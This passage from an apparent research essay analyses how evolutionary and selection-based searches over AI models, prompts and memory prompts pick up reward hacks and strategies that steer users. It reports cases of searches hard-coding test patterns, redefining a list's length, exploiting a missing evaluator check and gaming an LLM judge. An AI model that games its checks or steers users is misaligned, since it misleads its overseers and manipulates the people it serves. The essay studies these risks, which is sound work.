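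Evaluation noise weakens this effect by lowering the correlation. If true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and one test run adds random error with a standard deviation of 15, measured scores correlate with true scores at only 0.32. Repeating each test helps, but leaves fewer runs for new candidates. The table shows ways to use 90 runs in a single round, assuming that the correlation of 0.3 is with the true score.

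| Candidates | Runs each | Nominal bits | Correlation of measured and true score | Gain in true score | Gain in easy requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.32 | 3.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 30 | 3 | 4.9 | 0.50 | 5.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 9 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 5.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 18 | 2.3 | 0.82 | 4.7 points | 1.1 points |

The plan with the most nominal bits produces the smallest gain. A noisy benchmark therefore slows selection for steering and selection for better notes by the same proportion.

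If every round of search uses the same tests, gains from luck accumulate along with real ones, because offspring inherit features that happened to suit their parents to those tests. This may have affected the search in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The evolved programs improved less on test data than expected from their search scores. The researchers also found unintentional reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended task), so luck may not be the whole explanation.

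### Strategies that need two changes

A steering strategy might need two changes to a memory prompt, one to record which kinds of session earn good ratings and another to encourage those sessions. Suppose each change appears independently in one out of 1,000 proposals. If every proposal starts from the same prompt and the score rises only when both changes are present, the search needs about a million proposals on average to find the two together.

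If recording the ratings already helps a little, perhaps because it also makes the agent notice its mistakes, the search can keep that change after about 1,000 proposals. Finding the instruction to encourage well-rated sessions takes about 1,000 more, for a total of about 2,000, or a few thousand if noise sometimes hides the improvement. A strategy with three such changes would take about 3,000 proposals if each change helps as it is added, but about a billion if none helps until all three are present.

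The figure of a million applies if the search keeps returning to its starting prompt until something scores higher. Some searches replace the parent every round, so a change that has no effect on its own can survive by luck. With ten proposals per round, the winner has about a 1-in-500 chance of introducing one of the two changes. One of them enters the lineage after about 5,000 proposals, and the other appears about 1,000 later, provided that no edit has removed the first. The search can then find the pair in about 6,000 proposals. If each change lowers the score on its own, the search may need closer to a million.

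A small benefit may not speed this up much. If a change adds 1 point and the measured scores of ten candidates have a standard deviation of 7, a candidate with the change wins about 12% of the time instead of 10%.

People who run evolutionary searches often try to make difficult problems solvable in steps. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One wanted to cut every edge of a shape with five hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes, but the search did not get below six. A team member suggested that the reward was too sparse to show whether new ideas were getting closer. They discussed giving partial credit to sets of five hyperplanes that missed a few edges, with a high penalty for each miss. The mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges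 might be a very different problem from cutting them all.

Partial credit can create the same kind of path to an unwanted strategy. A memory benchmark that gives a rating after every session will reward a prompt that improves one session in 20, whereas a benchmark that requires success in all 20 will usually give that prompt no credit. Ratings for each session make it easier to find better notes, but also to build a steering strategy one piece at a time.

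### When the proposer reads the results

All these estimates treat a proposal as a random draw that earlier results affect only through the choice of parent. But a language model that reads earlier transcripts can aim its edits at whatever went wrong. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve the software around an agent, the proposer can examine the agent's past attempts, the expected answers and the validation scores. It can also run commands and search the web.

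Suppose reading transcripts raises the chance of proposing each of the two steering changes from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The pair then appears in one proposal out of 100, and a search can find it with about 6.6 bits of selection instead of 20. The other 13.3 bits come from the proposer's use of the transcripts and its prior knowledge, which the candidate count doesn't measure.

The mismatch can be much larger. Copying the answers to 30 four-way multiple-choice questions into a prompt transfers 60 bits in one proposal, while a blind search that got credit only for a perfect score would need about 10^18 guesses. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a similar real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code. The search repeatedly produced agents that had hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the tasks used for selection. *Evo-Bench* tries to prevent such leaks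 by isolating the agent from the proposer's files and having another AI system audit the full transcripts.

Honest learning similarly speeds up adaptation. Lo and Zhao simulate a population in which one member in 10,000 already has the best behavior for a new environment. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the growth lost to poor behavior. If the rest of the population also learns, closing a tenth of its remaining gap to the best behavior each generation and passing on the improvement, removing the same share takes about 22 generations.

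A capable proposer can also write a complex exploit in a single step. AlphaEvolve can't modify the function that scores its programs, but Bäuerle and colleagues report that one program defined a new kind of list and redefined its length. Random edits would have to produce several matching lines of code before such a trick raised the score, whereas a language model can write them all at once. Reward hacks remained common even though another AI agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started. One mathematician said that often, when a search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating." These reports come from interviews and don't measure how often exploits occur, so they don't show how many candidates a search typically generates before it finds one.

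*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which stored data a language model should discard to save memory. The evaluator initially failed to check that programs stayed within the memory limit, and the search produced programs that exploited the omission. In one run, the researchers rejected the program from iteration 1,264 as a reward hack and reported the one from iteration 1,073 instead. The proposer's instructions also left out a rule about which parts of the program it could edit, so some of the trouble came from an incomplete specification.

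Once an exploit appears, selection can spread it. In one run in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. Lo and Zhao show that when the evaluator has the wrong target, testing more variants only moves the population toward that target faster. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes using a separate agent to inspect each program and barring suspected exploits from becoming parents. This could keep later generations from building on a recognizable exploit, but a steering instruction that resembles ordinary advice about serving users well would be harder to catch.

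A developer can measure the proposer's contribution by running it with and without access to transcripts and counting how often each version proposes a given strategy. If access raises the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10, access adds 6.6 bits of optimization pressure toward that strategy, as much as choosing the best of 100 candidates.

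## Can selection without gradients match reinforcement learning?

Selection without gradients can match reinforcement learning on some benchmarks, at least for models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Several recent methods that only generate candidates and score them have matched or beaten reinforcement learning in mathematics, using no more computation. But picking the best candidates accounts for less of this success than it first appears. In the best-known experiment, most of the gain comes from having many models vote. The other strong methods either use every candidate's score to estimate a direction of improvement or have a language model read transcripts to find out what went wrong.

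### Guessing new weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested a very crude search method they call RandOpt. They made thousands of copies of a model, added different small random numbers to the weights of each copy, and tested every copy on the same 200 questions. They kept the copies with the highest scores. For each new question, every remaining copy gave an answer, and RandOpt returned the most common one.

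In the main comparison, Gan and Isola tried 5,000 copies and kept the top 50. They gave about as much training computation to PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, a method that also changes weights at random but over many rounds. Scoring a copy only requires generating answers, while PPO and GRPO need extra passes through the model to calculate their updates. By Gan and Isola's accounting, the same computation generates four times as many answers under RandOpt as under GRPO, and seven times as many as under PPO. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters.

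| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | USPTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 79.8 | 58.6 | 69.5 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 49.7 |
| Evolution strategies | 55.6 | 85.8 | 61.9 | 77.2 | 52.9 |
| RandOpt | 58.4 | 87.1 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 42.3 |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. RandOpt did best on the three mathematics tasks, slightly worse than the other methods on programming (MBPP), and clearly worse on classifying chemical reactions (USPTO).

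Random guessing can work only if good weights are common near the starting point. Gan and Isola define the solution density δ(m) as the probability that a random change to the weights raises the score by at least m. A search needs 1/δ guesses on average to find the first such change. The chance of finding at least one is about 63% after 1/δ guesses and 95% after 3/δ. If one guess in 1,000 improves the score by at least m, the search needs about 1,000 candidates, or 10 bits of selection. Solution density plays the same role here as the base rate of steering does in a search over memory prompts.

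The density rises with model size. On GSM8K, almost none of the random changes to a model with 0.5 billion parameters left it at least as good as before, compared with 64% for a model with 32 billion. RandOpt barely improved models that had not been pretrained. It seems to find abilities that earlier training has already put within reach. These abilities tend to be specialized, since the changes that helped most on one task often hurt on others.

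Picking the single best of 5,000 copies supplies 12.3 bits of selection, and keeping the top 1% supplies 6.6. The 6.6 bits measure how strongly the search selected each copy, not how much the finished system depends on the scores, so such a small figure doesn't rule out matching a reinforcement learning run. Specifying which 50 of the 5,000 copies survived takes about 400 bits, nearly twice the 208 bits in the 13-parameter TinyLoRA update. The vote adds a further improvement that no count of selection bits includes.

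### How much the vote contributes

In the table above, RandOpt answers every question 50 times and the other methods answer once. Gan and Isola also gave the other methods 50 votes. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this raised PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies from around 70% to about 79%. RandOpt scored 85%, so the extra votes removed more than half of its lead.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) left the weights unchanged. To choose the next token, a language model first computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and higher numbers make tokens more likely. For each candidate, Dufour and colleagues drew a random bias for every token and added it to that token's number. These biases stayed the same throughout every answer and were the only difference between candidates.

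They then selected 50 of 5,000 candidates and took a vote, using the code and data from the original experiment. Random biases and random weights gave statistically indistinguishable results for 22 of 28 model-task combinations. Each method was significantly better in three of the remaining six.

They also tried voting with no selection at all, by drawing 50 ordinary answers from the unmodified model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

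| Model and task | Single answer | Random weights, selection and vote | Random biases, selection and vote | Ordinary answers and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |

Ordinary voting, which uses zero bits of selection, reproduced all of RandOpt's gain on Countdown and 86% of its gain on MATH-500 for the stronger model. For the weaker model, it reproduced only 60% of the gain on Countdown. Selection helps the weaker model more because it removes candidates that are too unreliable for a vote to correct.

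Gan and Isola had also tested ordinary voting but found it much weaker, at 66.8% on the first task in the table. The amount of randomness in the sampling may explain the difference, since a vote among 50 nearly identical answers is little better than a single answer.

Dufour and colleagues also measured how much selection improved individual copies. On Countdown, the best copy of OLMo-3-7B improved by 11 points on the questions used for selection but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Selected copies averaged 69.7% on new questions, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen copies. At this level of accuracy, a score based on 200 questions has a standard error of around 3 points, so the top scores in a large search are mostly due to luck.

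The chemistry task shows that selection can favor a shortcut when real improvement is rare. Qwen2.5-1.5B classified 6.3% of reactions correctly. Selection and voting raised this to 31.9% with both random weights and random biases, exactly the score a program would get by always naming the most common class. Random noise contains no information about how a test works, but selection could still find this shortcut because random changes can easily make a model prefer one answer.

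Some of the gain on other tasks also came from better formatting. In Gan and Isola's breakdown of their 3-billion-parameter model's gain on GSM8K, putting answers in the required format contributed 19.0 percentage points and correcting wrong answers contributed 12.3. A large part of GRPO's improvement came from formatting too.

These experiments give little support to the idea that 6.6 bits of selection can match reinforcement learning. They suggest that the models could already solve many of the problems that reinforcement learning helped them solve, and that several methods that take little compute can bring out this ability. Dufour and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, and they don't rule out that changing the weights of larger models does something that output biases can't.

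Dufour and colleagues also prove that selection can't help if a candidate's random changes are redrawn for every question, because its score then carries no information about its later answers. Selection requires something that persists from the test to later use, as a memory prompt does. A good score can therefore reflect a lasting property of the prompt, including a tendency to steer users.

### Looking for one strong model

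A fairer comparison is between the single best copy and a single model trained by reinforcement learning. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures from the original experiment. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored 43.2% on MATH-500 and 58.8% on GSM8K. The best copy reached 48.5% and 67.9%, and the model trained with GRPO reached 54.1% and 72.1%. Best-of-5,000 therefore achieved about half of GRPO's improvement on MATH-500 and two-thirds on GSM8K, which is a respectable result for 12.3 bits of selection.

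Gan and Isola trained a single model to imitate the answers of the 50 copies. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this reached 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% when the copies voted. This training used gradients, though it took only about 2% as much compute as the search.

Cendra and colleagues tried to find a better single model while testing fewer candidates. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate, favoring those whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. This method works badly in billions of dimensions, so they searched only over how to combine 64 random directions in weight space and how large a change to make.

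With 200 candidates, this method matched or beat the best of 1,000 random copies in most of the tests. On GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 67.8%, compared with 66.1% for random copies and 61.5% for the starting model. On Countdown with the 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 19.7%, compared with 18.9% for random copies and 15.5% for the starting model. GRPO reached 32.6% on Countdown in Gan and Isola's experiment, although its measured starting point was lower.

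On MATH-500, searching harder produced worse models. Bayesian optimization achieved the highest scores on the selection questions for both model sizes that Cendra and colleagues tested, but the models it chose did worse than the starting models on new questions. When they ranked all 200 candidates from a GSM8K search, accuracy on the selection questions and on new questions rose together through the lower three-quarters of the ranking. In the top quarter, selection scores stopped being informative, rising from about 80% to 88% while accuracy on new questions stayed at around 68%.

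Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the lowest score among nine GSM8K runs from about 68.2% to 70.6%, and the highest from 71.0% to 73.5%.

Much better single models may exist. One of ten searches with the 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown found a copy that scored 34.5% on new questions, while the search with the next-highest selection score produced a copy that scored 21.3%. Cendra and colleagues couldn't find that region of parameter space again, even when searching the same 64 directions. At least in this case, the difficulty was reaching a good region rather than recognizing one.

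### Estimating a direction from random changes

Evolution strategies use the scores more fully than RandOpt, which keeps the top-scoring copies. Both methods begin by making randomly changed copies of a model, but evolution strategies combine all the changes into one update, giving positive weight to changes that scored above average and negative weight to those that scored below. They apply the update to the model and repeat.

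Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used only 30 copies per round. If εᵢ is the random change for copy i, and Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average, the new weights are

θ_new = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀)/30

where θ stands for the current weights and α sets the size of the step.

This improves the model because, on average, it follows the gradient without computing it. If scores change roughly linearly for small changes in the weights, a copy with change σε, where σ is the size of the noise, scores about R + σ(g · ε), where R is the current score and g is the gradient. Multiplying this score by ε and averaging over many random changes gives about σg. The R term averages to zero because positive and negative changes cancel, while the second term averages to σg.

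With 30 copies, the estimate is extremely rough. For a model with 3 billion weights, the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true gradient would be about √(30/3,000,000,000), or 0.0001, so nearly all the movement in each round is random. The method can still work if most random movement is harmless and only a few directions affect the score. Qiu and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why so few copies were enough.

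Averaging also uses more of the information in the scores than picking a winner does. Identifying the best of 30 copies gives at most 4.9 bits, while a complete ranking gives up to 108. Evolution strategies use at least as much detail as a ranking, because they also take into account how far apart the scores are. Although the method doesn't compute a gradient, it is closer to gradient training than to best-of-n.

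Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO on Countdown, using seven models and the same number of scored answers for every method. Evolution strategies reached the highest accuracy on every model. They raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. On the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters), they raised accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while PPO and GRPO never got above 0.5%.

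These results cover a single reasoning task, and the advantage looks smaller on other tasks. In Gan and Isola's table, evolution strategies beat GRPO by 23 points on Countdown but by less than 3 on GSM8K, and scored lower than GRPO on MATH-500.

The reinforcement learning results are also very sensitive to the setup. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model, and GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 8.1% to about 50% on Countdown. In Gan and Isola's experiment with the same model and task, GRPO reached only 10.0%, slightly below the model's starting score in that experiment. Selection beat GRPO there by more than 50 points, but that result alone would overstate selection's advantage. Differences in tuning can matter more than the choice between selection and gradients.

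Qiu and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. The reward didn't check whether an answer was correct, so a few meaningless symbols could score perfectly. GRPO sometimes learned to produce such symbols when its KL penalty was zero or small, but evolution strategies never did, even with no KL penalty. Evolution strategies also changed the model less, reaching a reward of 0.919 at a KL divergence of 0.81, while the best GRPO setting without hacking reached 0.911 at 1.59.

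One explanation is that evolution strategies reward the average score of nearby weight settings. Suppose an exploit scores 1 at one precise setting of the weights but 0 after any small change, while honest behavior still scores 0.8 after such changes. Nearly every randomly changed copy near the exploit will score 0, so the search moves toward the honest behavior. Qiu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence for it yet.

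Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives little reassurance about memory searches. The effect it describes would protect against fragile exploits, but an instruction to encourage highly rated requests is probably not fragile, because a model with slightly different weights would still understand and follow it. The experiment also tested only one easily hacked reward.

### Prompts from a proposer that reads transcripts

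Searches over prompts can use much richer feedback than a score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that gives a language model the transcript of each attempt, along with any text the evaluator produced, such as error messages. The language model works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA then tests the new prompt on a small batch of tasks. If the new prompt beats its parent there, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool of candidates.

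To choose the next parent, GEPA finds the prompts that do best on each individual task and draws from them at random, favoring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt that is mediocre on average but unusually good at a few tasks can therefore still become a parent and pass on its strengths. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score.

One of its prompts contains advice that blind mutation would almost never produce, which shows what the language model contributes. The task was to write a second search query after a first search had answered only part of a question. The starting prompt only named the inputs and the output. The evolved prompt explained that the missing documents often concern something broader than the first result. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the surrounding region, the next query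 should name the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, which changes only the prompts, with GRPO, which changes the model's weights, on six tasks. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task followed by scoring. GEPA scored 6% higher on average and up to 20% higher, using up to 35 times fewer rollouts (as few as about 700).

The information supplied by selection explains very little of this improvement. On one task, the winning prompt was candidate number 11. Picking the best of 20 prompts would supply 4.3 bits, and the small tests that new prompts must pass would add somewhat more. Most of the improvement must come from the proposer's reading of the transcripts and its prior knowledge.

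It is less clear whether GEPA needs its evolutionary component. Wahi points to later studies in which simpler prompt searches, or changes to the weights, did better on some tasks. If a language model that reads failures and revises one prompt can do as well, then GEPA's gains come mostly from the model that proposes revisions and very little from the pool of competing candidates.

As with RandOpt, some of the improvement comes from learning what the evaluator will accept. In an experiment from *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% with 445 scored attempts. The evolved prompt told the model to give only the final answer in a box and to write exact values instead of decimals. These rules turned near misses into exact matches with the answer key, so part of the higher score reflects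 better formatting rather than better mathematics. Answers also became shorter and arrived about 30% sooner. The result comes from one run of the search, and another run might produce a different prompt and gain.

### Why prompt length does not limit the change in behavior

Allowing only short edits to a prompt does not by itself keep a search safe, because a length limit restricts how many prompts the search can choose from, not what any one of them can do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token adds at most 16.6 bits, so there are at most about 2^332 prompts of 20 tokens.

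If a model would reply "pending" to a typical question with probability one in a trillion, but always does so when given the instruction "Reply only with the word pending," then the instruction produces a KL divergence of 27.6 nats for every question. Best-of-n would need about a trillion candidates per question to make the same change. By contrast, a developer could add 2,000 words of irrelevant background to the prompt and hardly affect the answers.

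*ESPO* (2026) introduces another prompt optimizer that learns from errors and provides a less extreme example. On tweet sentiment classification, GEPA and ESPO both started from a deliberately poor 609-character prompt that scored 37.6%. GEPA's 1,279-character prompt scored 68.6%, while ESPO's 774-character prompt scored 74.8%, so the shorter prompt raised accuracy more.

Wahi distinguishes limits on the text, such as a maximum number of edits, from limits on behavior. To apply a limit on behavior, a developer has to run the old and new prompts on the same inputs and compare what the system does. For a memory prompt, this comparison would have to span many sessions, because an instruction about what to record may have no visible effect until a later session retrieves the record.

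### A judge that preferred certain words

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt searches on commercial work such as reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance. In the compliance tests, human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke a rule, which words were at fault and why. An AI agent had to do the same, and a language model judged whether its explanation meant the same as the reviewer's.

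One edit to the agent's prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. But the agent's precision in identifying defects in contracts did not change. Wahi found that the edit had made the agent adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary.

The test sets were small, with between 9 and 100 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. However, repeating an unchanged test usually altered the result by at most one case, or 11 points in the smallest set, so a rise of 57 points is very unlikely to be noise. Wahi doesn't report how many candidates the search tried before finding this edit, so this example can't be used to estimate a base rate.

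In another case, the search rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. One proposal replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text with no ratings in it, and the evaluation software filled in a 3 for every missing rating. Because the experts' average was near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search selected the placeholder prompt.

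Neither edit influenced later sessions, but both show how easily a prompt search can raise the score without improving performance on the task. A separate measure of precision revealed the first problem, which the judge's pass rate alone would not have shown.

### Rejecting candidates or training against a test

Selection may still be safer than training when a developer has an imperfect test for bad behavior. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developer intended, and one idea in ten works. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer keeps training new models until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. This takes between five and six attempts on average.

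The developer could instead make the test part of the training objective. Suppose a tiny change to the weights is always enough to get a misaligned model through the test. Training could then easily satisfy the objective by making that change and leaving the model misaligned. Nearly every model would pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10%.

Rejecting models that fail a test differs from training models to pass it, because rejection does not change how the models are generated. Passing the test is good evidence of alignment among the models the generator already produces, and it remains good evidence after the failures are rejected. Training can produce models that pass for reasons other than alignment, which almost never happened before.

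This argument depends on how well the test works and how common good candidates are. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

It also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. They may all depend on the same facts about how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one idea in five works and a 50% chance that none do. The average success rate is still one in ten, but a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a model that passes in either case. In the first case that model has a 69% chance of being aligned, and in the second it has none. The overall chance is therefore about 35%, not 50%, and each failed attempt should make the developer more pessimistic.

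Training against a test can also make models more likely to be aligned. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate. In the original example, the odds before the test are 1/9 and the ratio is 9, so a passing model has a one-half chance of being aligned. Training might reduce the ratio to 1, making the test useless, but also guide models toward good behavior early on, before they can fake it. If two-thirds of models then turned out aligned, training would give better results than rejection. Which effect is larger depends on the test and on when training uses it, so neither procedure is always better.

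Few real searches simply draw independent candidates until one passes. RandOpt comes close, since its copies don't depend on one another's scores. Evolution strategies and GEPA use earlier results to decide what to try next, which makes them more like training. In a search over memory prompts, a developer might add a check for steering and reject every prompt that fails it. If the proposer receives the results, it can learn to write steering prompts that pass. The developer can reduce this risk by hiding the results from the proposer and using the check only on the finalists.

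## Has an outer loop ever found a strategy that pays only later?

An outer loop has found a strategy whose reward comes only later, but only in very simple experiments. Krueger and colleagues trained learners that responded only to their immediate reward, and the learners maximized it. When the researchers kept the reward the same but added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, large populations often came to give up immediate reward for a bigger reward one step later. But the strategy was very easy to find, because about half of the learners leaned toward it before training began.

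### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behavior would raise the score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behavior more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden. For example, a model could raise its test score by memorizing the answers, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

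A recommendation system can become more accurate over time by driving away users who are hard to predict. Training it only on the accuracy of its current prediction doesn't reward this, but an outer loop that compares systems after users have had time to leave can. Even then, the system may not learn to drive users away, because working out which articles make them leave may be too hard, or because predicting current users better may improve its score more.

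These distinctions make a negative result hard to interpret. If a search over memory prompts finds no steering, the benchmark may not reward steering, or the search may have been too small to find any. To reduce this ambiguity, Krueger and colleagues designed "unit tests" so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Playing against one's past self

The main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects without observing what it did before.

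| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns a reward 1/2 higher than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages a reward of 0, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects.

The inner loop was REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the weight training gives to a reward one step later, so a rate of zero makes the learner myopic, meaning its updates ignore all later rewards. A myopic learner should defect, so defecting passes the test. Cooperation counts as failure because it stands for influencing the future when the designer wanted only good performance now.

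The outer loop was population-based training, which ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval and varied their learning rate. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

The learners almost always passed without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially in larger populations and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying. Larger populations are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner. Each policy was a single number, drawn from a standard normal distribution and then converted into a probability of defecting, so about 1.4% of learners started out cooperating at least 90% of the time. The chance of including at least one such learner is 13% in a population of 10 and 76% in a population of 100. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, similarly reports that populations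 of 10 or fewer can do worse on ordinary tasks because they lack diversity.

Shorter intervals help the outer loop because the inner loop is always pushing learners toward defection. Calculating from the reward table, a learner following the average REINFORCE update would take about 870 steps to fall from 73% cooperation to 50% at the lowest initial learning rate, 0.01, and about nine steps at the highest, 1.0. Copying after every step means cooperative learners can spread before the inner loop changes them much, whereas many will have become defectors first if copying happens every 100 steps. The outer loop may also have favored low learning rates, which preserve a cooperative starting policy.

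Each round of copying is weak selection. It doubles the share of the top fifth and eliminates the bottom fifth, for a KL divergence of 0.4 bits. The outer loop's strength came from repeating this many times.

A second unit test used supervised learning. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best immediate prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other exactly zero at the next step, and so easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, but it lowers the total error over the two steps if the other number's variance is larger than 0.25. Ordinary training passed this test too, and adding population-based training again led to failures.

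### Why the outer loop favored cooperation

Learners also failed when the outer loop compared them after every step. The outer loop's longer horizon can't explain those failures. It could explain the other results, since a longer horizon than the inner loop's makes later benefits count in the outer loop's comparisons.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it inherits. A learner that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably receiving the benefit. Suppose one learner cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%, and neither has changed recently. On any single step, the more cooperative learner scores higher 81% of the time and the other scores higher 16% of the time. Selection on immediate reward therefore favors the cooperator, even though defecting would have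 given either learner a higher reward at that step.

The paper illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of them. The copy also earns 1/2 on its first step, because it inherits a cooperative state, but the original now earns −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. Defecting therefore brings a gain only once in each environment. If no learner switches again, both defectors are soon earning −1/2, and the outer loop replaces them with cooperators.

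Two control experiments distinguished between the explanations. In the first, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that maximized total reward over the whole interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon is therefore enough to produce cooperation without population-based training.

The second control used Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount rate of zero. With these settings, Q-learning estimates the average reward each action has earned so far and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. Its estimate for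 cooperating can therefore be at least as high as its estimate for defecting. In three of the first five runs the paper presents, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

That figure overstates how often Q-learning fails. In the full set, 10 of 30 runs failed. But the researchers had to start each agent in a cooperative state with an artificial memory of having defected and received −1/2. Without this help, the agents always learned to defect. Once established, though, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Occasional defections raised the estimate for defecting, but repeated defections lowered it again, so the estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close.

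REINFORCE on its own doesn't make this mistake. Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode" (Section 2.2.1 of "Scheming AIs")*, explains that such methods compare actions within a situation and give the policy no credit for having reached a good one. He is unsure whether this always holds, since an unexpectedly good situation might reinforce whatever the policy tends to do. In this game, it holds on average. The agent draws each action afresh from its current policy, so it cooperates at its usual rate whether the state it inherits is good or bad. The inherited state's effects on the update therefore cancel out, leaving the 1/2 advantage of defecting.

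### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to a rival.

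Suppose a share q of the population cooperates. Without swapping, a consistent cooperator earns 0 and a consistent defector earns −1/2. With swapping, a learner inherits a cooperative state with probability q regardless of its own policy, so a cooperator averages q − 1 and a defector averages q − 1/2. Swapping therefore turns cooperation's advantage of 1/2 into a disadvantage of 1/2.

Swapping reduced failures to near the baseline in both unit tests, and none of the Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The main exception was a population of 10 with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The researchers don't explain this, but chance may quickly fill such a small population with copies of one cooperative learner, so that the learners who benefit from its cooperation are its own copies.

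Context swapping would be awkward to apply to a search over memory prompts. A developer could move prompts between simulated users after every session, leaving each user's notes in place, so that no prompt benefited from the way it had influenced a user. But this would also remove the reward for writing useful notes, because they, like notes that steer the user, take effort now and improve a prompt's score in later sessions.

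### A recommender that changed its audience

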